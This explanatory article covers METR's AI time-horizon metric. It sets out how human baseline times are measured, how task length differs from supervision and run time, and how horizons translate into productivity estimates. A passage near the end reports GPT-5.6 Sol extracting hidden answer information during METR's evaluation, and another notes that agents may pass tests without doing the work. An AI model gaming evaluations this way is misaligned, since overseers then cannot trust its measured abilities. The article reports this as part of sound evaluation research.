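# AI Time Horizons and Human Time: Unaided Work, Supervision and Productivity Estimates

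## What a time horizon measures and which kinds of time it leaves out

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. The best-known version comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. When METR gives a system a 50% time horizon of eight hours, it predicts that the system will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours without the AI. The eight hours do not measure how long the AI runs or how long someone spends supervising it, which includes instructing it, watching it, and checking and correcting its output.

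METR tests AI agents. An agent is an AI model plus a program that gives it tools, such as a command line, and returns the result of each action to it until the task ends. Researchers usually compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare because most benchmarks cover only one domain or one level of difficulty. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein described the time horizon as an attempt to put many years of progress on a single axis.

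In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 software and research tasks, timed people on most of them, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success to the human time. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A much longer one, which takes eight hours, is to make a Python program for testing trades run about thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

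OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes on these tasks in 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America 2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and that it still scores difficulty by human time.

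### Four kinds of time in one task

Suppose a programmer does the eight-hour trading-software task with an agent instead of alone. The eight hours come from the benchmark, and the other figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The programmer starts at nine in the morning and spends an hour writing instructions on how fast the program must become, which behaviour must not change and how to test it. The agent then works for two hours while the programmer works on a different project. At noon the programmer returns and spends two hours reading the agent's code, testing it and correcting mistakes. The programmer then spends an hour writing a missing part by hand and finishes the task at three in the afternoon.

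| Kind of time | What counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided human time | The time a skilled person takes to do the task without AI | 8 hours |
| Human time with AI | All the time the person spends on the task when using AI | 4 hours |
| Supervision time (a part of human time with AI) | Instructing, watching, checking and correcting the AI | 3 hours |
| Elapsed time | Clock time from the start of the task to its end, whoever is working | 6 hours |
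| Agent run time | The time the agent itself works, added up over agents if several run at once | 2 hours |

When a person works alone without a break, human time and elapsed time are the same eight hours. With an agent they can differ, and each quantity in the table can change while the others stay the same. If the programmer had watched the agent work, human time with AI would have been six hours instead of four, and the work would still have finished at three o'clock. Two agents working side by side for those two hours would have doubled the agent run time to four hours without changing the elapsed time, provided that checking two sets of code took no longer than checking one. If the programmer had written the instructions at five in the afternoon and returned at nine the next morning, the work would have finished at noon, nineteen hours after it started, with the same four hours of human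 time. The unaided human time is eight hours in all of these cases, and the time horizon is based only on that.

Waiting is hard to classify. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for grading agents by how long their tasks would take a competent person, counts only active work and leaves out passive waiting. Researchers who time people working with AI often do the same. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of "active human time". This convention suits the programmer above, who had another project to turn to. But it makes the AI look better than it should when the person waits in front of the screen because the agent will need an answer in four minutes. That kind of waiting is a form of watching and belongs in human time with AI.

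### Two meanings of "unaided"

Writers on this subject use "unaided", "alone" and "on its own" for both people and AI agents. A person works unaided when no AI helps, and an agent works unaided when no person steps in after the first instruction. If an agent finishes a task unaided, the result is called an autonomous success.

A time horizon combines how long tasks take people working without AI with how often a model completes them without human help. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines the 50% horizon as the length of tasks, measured by how long they take human professionals, that a model can complete autonomously with 50% probability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) combines the two in the same way, reporting that the company's agents now complete nearly half of "two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own". The two to four hours are an estimate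 of how long the work takes humans, and "on their own" refers to the agents.

A time horizon therefore compares an AI working alone with a person working alone. The programmer's day in the example combined the agent's effort with the person's, and METR's benchmark has no tasks of that kind. In a later METR note on the metric's limitations, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole project with no feedback. Kwa wrote that there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involves repeated interaction with a human. Nobody recorded any supervision either, so it cannot be calculated from the horizon alone.

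The human side of the comparison is not entirely free of AI. On HCAST, the largest group of tasks, Kwa and colleagues threw out attempts in which the people they had hired used forbidden AI tools. On the seven machine-learning research problems of RE-Bench, all of which they rated at eight hours, the hired people had AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the human scores.

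### Task length is not running time

METR says on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a time horizon measures "the difficulty of a task, rather than the time an AI spends". Many readers take an eight-hour horizon to mean that the agent can work alone for eight hours, and METR answers "No" to that question on the same page. A summary of a talk by METR's Joel Becker on the conference site AI Engineer likewise describes the horizon as a success threshold, not a runtime. Outside METR, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons with a different statistical method and described the fitted curve as a function that converts human time into difficulty for an AI.

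The usual wording makes it easy to misread a time horizon as the length of time an AI system works on its own. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, introduced METR as a group that tests how long AI systems "can autonomously handle" hard tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that aims to clarify the field's vocabulary, offers "autonomy time" as another name for the time horizon, though its definition correctly gives the length in human time.

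According to METR, agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would. They take fewer actions, often write in one go what a programmer would write in several drafts, and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact run times because they vary greatly with the company hosting the model and with the agent's set-up. An agent that finished the eight-hour task in two hours, as in the example, would fit this pattern and would still have completed an eight-hour task.

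A long run can also be a bad sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long agent runs, notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the length of a run often reflects mistakes. The example it uses throughout is a 22-minute run of 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

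An agent with a modest time horizon could also spend days on repetitive work, such as a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work between them. It wants long tasks to be ones in which later steps depend on what earlier steps revealed, as when each repair to a faulty system exposes a new fault.

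*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether agents can work for a set period. The benchmark consists of 222 tasks, each with an instruction to work for a certain time, from about a minute to several days. A run counts as on time if its length is within 5% of the request. OpenAI's Astra worked for the requested time and Anthropic's Fable did not, although both are among the most capable models available. Controlling one's own running time is evidently a different ability from doing the task well, and a time horizon measures only task skill.

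### Task length is not time saved

For anyone planning staff or budgets, the more serious mistake is to read an eight-hour horizon as eight hours taken off a worker's day. The newsletter Natural20 made this mistake in *the scariest chart in ai*, where it described METR's 14.5-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as nearly two full work days of expert labour, replaced in a single AI session. METR made that estimate before correcting an error in its fitting.

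In the example, the programmer saved four hours because the agent succeeded and only four hours of human work remained. At the 50% horizon, about half of attempts fail, and the failures are not spread evenly across tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person handing over a task usually doesn't know which group it falls in, so somebody has to check the work. If the trading-software agent had produced nothing usable, the programmer would have spent three hours instructing and checking and then eight hours doing the job by hand, eleven in all.

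Kwa also writes in the METR note that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some work is so sensitive to errors, and so hard to verify, that it needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation. Kwa expects that an AI needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and that each intervention will then take more labour.

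METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have no prior familiarity with them. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. An engineer who has maintained the same code for years may need much less time, so a saving calculated from the contractor's time would be too large for that engineer. The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results, whereas a working day includes colleagues, unclear requests and results that nobody can grade automatically. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, but reports that some chief executives have changed strategy because they expect that AI may replace whole departments.

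### Why productivity needs a second human time

Productivity is how much a person gets done per hour. To find out whether AI has raised it on a given task, one needs to know how long the task takes a person without AI and how long it takes with AI. Dividing the first time by the second gives the time savings factor, which in the example is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. A benchmark that yields a time horizon provides the time without AI but not the time with it.

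A time horizon leaves out the time a person spends working with the agent, which can determine whether the AI saves time. A second programmer might use the same agent on the same task, but for a bank where a wrong trade is expensive. If this programmer spends ten hours because they read every line, rerun every test and rewrite what looks doubtful, the time savings factor is 0.8. The AI has made the work slower, even though the agent's horizon is the same for both programmers.

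According to Kwa's METR note, converting a horizon into a speed-up would require measuring how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, on tasks of known length with an AI of known horizon. Kwa adds that this takes much richer data than a benchmark provides, such as screen recordings or logs from a code editor. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes estimating how long each task takes a person without AI, say 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then timing a person doing it with the newest agent. The post estimates that a study of fifty tasks averaging an hour of assisted work would cost around $10,000 for each new model.

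The meaning of a speed-up depends on which two human times it compares. In METR's study of a fixed research task, people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people working with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8. Both groups had AI, so the figure measures the gain from changing models, not the gain over working without AI.

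## How benchmarks measure unaided human time

METR finds out how long a task takes a skilled person by paying people to do it and timing them. It calls each timed attempt a baseline. Every later step of the method uses these times as the measure of a task's difficulty.

### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues drew their 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended research problems, such as cutting the running time of a script that trains a language model. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 questions that take people one to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR's researchers wrote SWAA because the other two sets contain nothing easy enough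 for models as weak as GPT-2 (2019).

An HCAST task comes with written instructions, any files it needs and a program that scores the result. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same software environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. METR paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than the other people timed on it. Across the three task sets, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

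The rules were not the same for each set, and they differ on AI tools:

| Task set | Whom METR timed | How it set the task length | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Hired professionals | Average of successful attempts, or an estimate if there were none | Attempts with "disallowed AI tools" thrown out |
| RE-Bench | Hired professionals | Fixed at eight hours | Allowed |
| SWAA | METR's own staff | Average of successful attempts | No rule stated |

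The phrase "disallowed AI tools" could mean that METR banned every AI tool on HCAST or only some of them. METR adds on its page of current estimates that the people it times generally get the same instructions and "affordances" (tools and access) as the agents. The missing rule hardly matters for SWAA, because consulting a chatbot wouldn't save time on a question that takes ten seconds.

On RE-Bench, the hired people had eight hours to get the best score they could, rather than working until they reached a target. The average score of those who worked between seven and nine hours became the pass mark for agents. If the people used AI tools, that could therefore raise the pass mark but not shorten the task.

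### From times to a horizon

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people this is the square root of the product of their times, and for three it is the cube root. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Most completion times tend to be close together, with a few much longer, and the geometric mean gives the long ones less weight. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average does.

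Each agent then attempts every task several times, about eight in the 2025 study, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log h − log t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. With natural logarithms the formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), which shows that only the ratio of task length to horizon matters. A standard procedure called logistic regression finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Kwa and colleagues gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that twenty crossword puzzles would not dominate the result.

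An invented agent with eight attempts at each of four tasks shows how the fit works:

| Human time | Successes out of 8 | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 63% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 38% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% | 13% |

The best fit has h = 2 hours and β ≈ 0.9, so the agent's 50% horizon is two hours, although it never attempted a two-hour task. At p = 0.8, (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, 4.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

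Because two numbers describe the whole curve, results on hard tasks affect the prediction for easy ones. Suppose a newer version of the agent solves the 16-hour task three times out of eight instead of once, and does as well as before on the other three tasks. The refitted 50% horizon rises to about 3.4 hours, but the 80% horizon falls to about 18 minutes, even though the agent did no worse on any task. Thomas Kwa warns of this effect in a METR note and advises against treating the 80% horizon as an independent estimate. He also explains that METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take, by his estimate, about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

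### If the timed people had used AI

If METR timed everyone again with AI tools and they finished every task in half the time, the four tasks in the example would take 7.5 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours. The agent's successes and failures would not change, but its 50% horizon would drop to one hour and its 80% horizon to 13 minutes.

If METR timed people using AI, the time saved would vary from task to task. If AI shortened long tasks more than short ones, the strongest agents' horizons would fall most, because they lie among the long tasks, and growth in horizons would look slower than it does on METR's chart. If AI slowed people down on some tasks, horizons in that range would rise. The baseline times would also go out of date whenever a better model appeared, and METR would have to pay for all of them again. Comparing an agent working alone with a person using AI could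 help a company decide whether to keep a person involved, but it would be a poor way to track progress over several years.

Horizons also come out lower on RE-Bench, but for a different reason. The people who did its tasks had AI, which raised the pass mark, so some agents fail where they would have passed against unaided people. This affects only seven tasks, but they made up half of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the 2025 suite.

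### Choices that move the number

METR's averages leave out failed attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench together, 286 of 558 baselines succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of the failures reveal little about the task, because some people lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, and the pay encouraged them to quit hard tasks quickly for ones where they expected to earn more. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them longer than that. Ignoring this makes tasks look shorter than they are, which makes the horizons too low. The bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

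Kwa and colleagues also fitted their curve to the people's own results, which gave a horizon of about an hour and a half. By one natural reading, the horizon should be about eight hours, because the people were paid for up to eight hours' work. Kwa and colleagues consider the fitted figure artificially low because of the pay scheme.

The choice of average matters less. According to Kwa's note, using the arithmetic mean would make task lengths about 25% longer and raise horizons too.

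The largest known difference in completion time is between outsiders and people who know the code. METR gave issues from one of its own software projects to both the project's maintainers and hired contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Agents failed all 30 attempts at the simplest issue for maintainers, adding comments to ten files, which took maintainers under five minutes. The experiment covered only a handful of issues, so the ratio is uncertain, but the results suggest that a task that takes a newcomer two hours may take a maintainer only 10 or 20 minutes.

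Even on self-contained tasks, people spend some of the measured time getting oriented. METR's researchers reviewed recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. Such a bias could lengthen or shorten horizons. Kwa concedes that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, which would shorten horizons, while a sample closer to the average software engineer would probably be slower and lengthen them.

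METR did not time people on every task. In the 2025 study, researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks from looser test runs and from similar tasks. The share of estimated tasks grew in the larger suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January. METR had timed people on only five of that suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the upper end of the scale, where the strongest models now fall, is based mostly on expert judgment.

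An error of this kind can distort the results more than the choice of average. If METR overstated every task length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length also distorts the trend, a concern Kwa's note credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Wrong lengths for the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

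METR found a similar error in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from open-source projects. Its makers asked annotators to estimate how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code. Kwa and colleagues timed their own contractors on four of the tasks marked as under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The estimates were about right for longer tasks, so the error made older models look much weaker and the growth in horizons much faster. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

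### Two reanalyses

METR treats each task's length as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, dropped that assumption. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. People differ greatly in how long they take on the same task, and if all the timings were off in the same direction by that much, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

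These results fit the formula. Multiplying every task length by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the distance between an old model and a new one stays the same on a logarithmic scale. This is also why METR trusts its trend more than any single estimate. In their 2025 forecast, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after OpenAI's o1. If all horizons were half as long as measured, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to its stronger people. That would make long tasks look too short and could change the doubling time, and only METR has the data to check.

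Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the shape of the curve. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is not much harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

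They tested their version by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting the results on the others. It did better than a refined version of METR's curve on all 12 of their measures. The corrections are largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals. Repeated attempts at the same task also give less information than independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, an agent would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but this happened on 83%.

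Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each AI system an ability score, which does not depend on converting difficulty into human minutes. When rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of literal human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. They also assume that the tasks are realistic and that METR timed them properly, so their results cannot answer the objections about contractors and estimated lengths.

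### Current horizons and doubling times

The January suite shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human time of 26 others, then measured some of the same models again:

| Model | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks | 95% interval, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
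| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The new estimates mostly lie within the old intervals, but the weakest models' estimates fell and the strongest models' rose, which makes progress look faster. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. Since 2024, they had doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones. Since 2019, they had doubled about every 196 days on both. Part of the recent speed-up therefore depends on which tasks METR counts. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

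By spring 2026 the suite was too easy for the strongest models. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to fit the curve well, so the upper limit of its estimated time horizon becomes a guess. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months before, but that its interval was too wide to tell whether progress had really accelerated. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model's 80% horizon at four hours and contrasts it with horizons of minutes on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

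Cheating has become another source of error. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and caught it extracting hidden information about the correct answers. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, about 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a far larger gap than errors in human timing would explain.

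METR's November 2026 update added tasks to extend the range. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says these tasks are "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones, which implies that METR judged at least some of the lengths instead of timing them. It has little choice with tasks this long, since a single baseline could take a skilled person weeks. The concern about estimated lengths therefore applies even more to the new tasks than to the old ones. On tasks where a program can check the answer, capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

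The results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. Kinniment and colleagues included several because they matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Opus 5.5 and other recent models reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. One explanation for the weaker results is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check them.

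The 2025 study had found a milder version of this gap. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate several things at once. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. The average task had 3.2 features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Agents improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests the gap will narrow as models improve, but these tasks were much cleaner than most jobs. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-check tasks.

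### No measurement of supervision

Kwa said in January 2026, before METR added its judgment tasks, that no task involved repeated interaction with a human. According to Newsroom America, people take part in the judgment tasks at the end, when they grade the finished work. This makes the human role visible, unlike automatic scoring, because a researcher has to read a proposed test before rejecting it.

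METR came closest to measuring supervision in a small experiment on its own software. The maintainers marked the agents' solutions as they would review a colleague's code, and Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the marking took. It averaged 3.5 minutes per solution for maintainers and 8 minutes for contractors. For every issue, marking took less time than doing the work, even though maintainers had fixed the easiest issues themselves in only five minutes. The marks also distinguished solutions that were ready to use from those that needed small changes first, but Kwa and colleagues did not time those changes.

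## From task length to hours saved

A benchmark supplies the unaided human time and the agent's success rate. Combined with the time a person spends on instructions, checking and failed attempts, these give the expected human time with AI:

H = I + C + (1 − p) · R

Here I is the time spent instructing the agent, C is the time spent checking its work, p is the agent's success rate, and R is the time the person needs to do or repair the work by hand after a failure. "Expected" means averaged over many tasks of the same kind. The person instructs and checks every time but works by hand only in the fraction 1 − p of cases where the agent fails. If a failed attempt leaves nothing usable, R equals T, the unaided human time. The time savings factor is T divided by H.

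The formula assumes that checking catches every failure, that work which passes needs no changes, and that the person has something else to do while the agent runs.

### An eight-hour task

Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours attempts a task that takes a skilled person eight hours. The person spends 20 minutes on instructions and 60 minutes on checking. In half of the cases the agent fails and the person does the whole task by hand, which adds four hours on average:

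H = 20 + 60 + 0.5 × 480 = 320 minutes, or about 5.3 hours

The time savings factor is 480 ÷ 320 = 1.5. The 320 minutes is an average. The person finishes after 80 minutes when the agent succeeds and after 560 minutes when it fails.

Counting only the instructions would give a factor of 24, because 20 minutes of typing seems to have produced a day's work. That leaves out 300 of the 320 minutes. The factor changes a great deal with what one assumes about failures and waiting:

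| Assumption | Human time | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| Only instructing counts | 20 minutes | 24 |
| The agent never fails | 80 minutes | 6 |
| It fails half the time, and a failed attempt halves the remaining work | 200 minutes | 2.4 |
| It fails half the time and leaves nothing usable | 320 minutes | 1.5 |
| As in the row above, and the person also watches a two-hour run | 440 minutes | 1.1 |

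The factor of 6 is an upper limit. It equals the unaided time divided by the supervision time, so a better model raises it only if people spend less time instructing the model and checking its work.

At the 50% horizon, the ceiling is much lower. If every failure means starting again, the factor is 1 ÷ (S/T + 0.5), where S is supervision time (I + C). This factor is always below 2, whether an agent with a one-hour horizon is doing one-hour tasks or an agent with a one-month horizon is doing one-month tasks.

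Gains are larger on tasks well below the horizon. On METR's fitted curve with a slope of 0.9, the agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 78% of two-hour tasks and 22% of 32-hour tasks. If supervision always takes a sixth of the unaided time, the factor is 2.6 on the two-hour tasks and 1.06 on the 32-hour ones.

### When handing over a task pays

AI saves time on average when H is smaller than T. If failed attempts leave nothing usable, this happens when

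p > S / T

The break-even success rate is supervision time divided by unaided time. For the eight-hour task it is 80 ÷ 480, or 17%, so even an agent that succeeds only 20% of the time saves a little time on average. For a one-hour task that needs 30 minutes of supervision, the break-even rate is 50%. Delegating short tasks is less likely to save time because even a small task takes some time to explain and its result takes some time to read.

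A person who knows the work well also needs a higher success rate from AI to save time. In METR's experiment on its own software, contractors took at least five times as long as the project's maintainers. If a maintainer could do the eight-hour task in 96 minutes, the break-even rate would rise to 83%. With the same 80 minutes of supervision and a 50% success rate, the maintainer would need 128 minutes with AI, a factor of 0.75. Maintainers also check work faster than outsiders, and if their supervision took only 40 minutes, the factor would be about 1.1.

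Failed attempts also affect the time saved. If a failed attempt halves the remaining work, handing over the eight-hour task saves time even if the agent never fully succeeds, since 80 minutes of supervision and four hours of repair total 5 hours 20 minutes. A failed attempt can also add work, for example if the person must restore files the agent damaged. If the work by hand then takes ten hours instead of eight, the break-even success rate doubles to 33%.

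Instead of doing the work by hand, the person could ask the agent to try again. If attempts were independent, repeating until one succeeded would take S ÷ p on average, which is 160 minutes for the eight-hour task. In a July review of ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) describes a similar measure in money, the cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. The break-even rate for retrying without limit is again S ÷ T, so the option to retry doesn't make an agent worth using if a single attempt isn't worthwhile.

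Repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. In METR's data, an agent either succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of tasks. If attempts were independent, allowing one retry on the eight-hour task would raise the factor from 1.5 to 2.0. But if the agent always succeeded on half of such tasks and always failed on the other half, a retry would lower the factor to 1.3, because on the tasks it failed, the person would give instructions and check the work twice before starting by hand.

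### The uplift equation

For turning measured human times into a research speed-up, Thomas Kwa's METR note points to "the uplift equation". The equation is

speed-up = t_human ÷ (t_prompt + t_generate + t_check + p_fail · t_human)

It matches the formula above when a failure adds the full unaided time, except that it also includes the time the AI takes to generate its output. It describes a programmer who waits for the AI in a code editor and reads every line, so generation time limits the speed-up. If the AI takes a third as long as the person would to write the code, the speed-up cannot exceed 3, even if prompting and checking take no time.

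If the agent is reliable enough that nobody reads all its code, the checking term in the equation can be replaced by the added chance of a bug multiplied by the time the bug would waste. Skipping the 60-minute check on the eight-hour task would save no time on average if it added a 5% chance of an error that wasted 20 hours. Obvious failures would still have to be redone.

When good tests already exist, prompting takes less time because the tests help define the task. The main risk is then that the agent cheats by passing the tests without doing the work. The equation multiplies the chance of cheating by the loss it would cause. That chance is not negligible for strong models, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

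Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did nearly the same calculation with measured inputs in *GDPval*. They collected work tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare AI and human results without being told which was which. For 220 of these tasks, the experts who wrote them reported an average unaided time of 404 minutes, and others checked the reported times. Assessing a result took 109 minutes. The researchers used the share of comparisons that the AI won as its success rate.

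| Model | Win rate | Human time ÷ AI run time | Factor with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 produced its results 90 times faster than the experts, but the expected time saving was only about 11% once review and redoing were included. The break-even win rate is review time divided by expert time (109 ÷ 404), or 27%, and slightly more with the AI's own run time added. GPT-4o falls below this rate and o4-mini just above it. Newer models are much stronger than these 2025 models, but with the same review time, an 80% win rate would still make the work only about 2.1 times faster, and a 100% win rate would make it 3.7 times faster.

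Some of the assumptions in *GDPval* make AI look better than it should. The calculation leaves out the time spent writing instructions, although the tasks came with unusually complete ones, and the harm from disastrous mistakes, which graders found in roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing results. The calculation also makes AI look worse than it should by counting every result that lost the comparison as a total failure. The most common verdict on GPT-5's losing results was "acceptable but subpar", so many would have needed fixing rather than redoing.

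### Why doubling the horizon does not double automation

The formula shows how much it matters if, as Kwa expects, a stronger agent's rarer failures each take more human labour.

Doubling the horizon cuts the failures on a given task by less than half. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.9, the success rate on the eight-hour task rises from 50% to 65% when the horizon doubles to 16 hours, then to 78% at 32 hours and 87% at 64 hours. With supervision fixed at 80 minutes, the time savings factor rises from 1.5 to 1.9, 2.6 and 3.3, so an eightfold increase in the horizon slightly more than doubles it.

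To test Kwa's point about harder failures, suppose that the agent currently fails half the time and that each failure takes four hours to repair, which gives a factor of 2.4. A better model then fails only a quarter of the time:

| Time to repair each failure | Human time | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| Still 4 hours | 140 minutes | 3.4 |
| 6 hours | 170 minutes | 2.8 |
| 8 hours | 200 minutes | 2.4 |

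The gain disappears if each failure takes twice as long to repair. It also disappears if each task needs an extra hour of checking, which could happen if the remaining mistakes were harder to spot. Even in the most favourable row, the share of human time that AI removes rises from 58% to 71%, which is far from double.

Kwa's claim about harder failures is an expectation, not a measurement. A stronger agent might instead leave better partial work or report clearly where it got stuck. If repairs fell to two hours, the factor would be 4.4. Settling this requires timing people as they repair the failures of weaker and stronger models, which METR's benchmark does not do.

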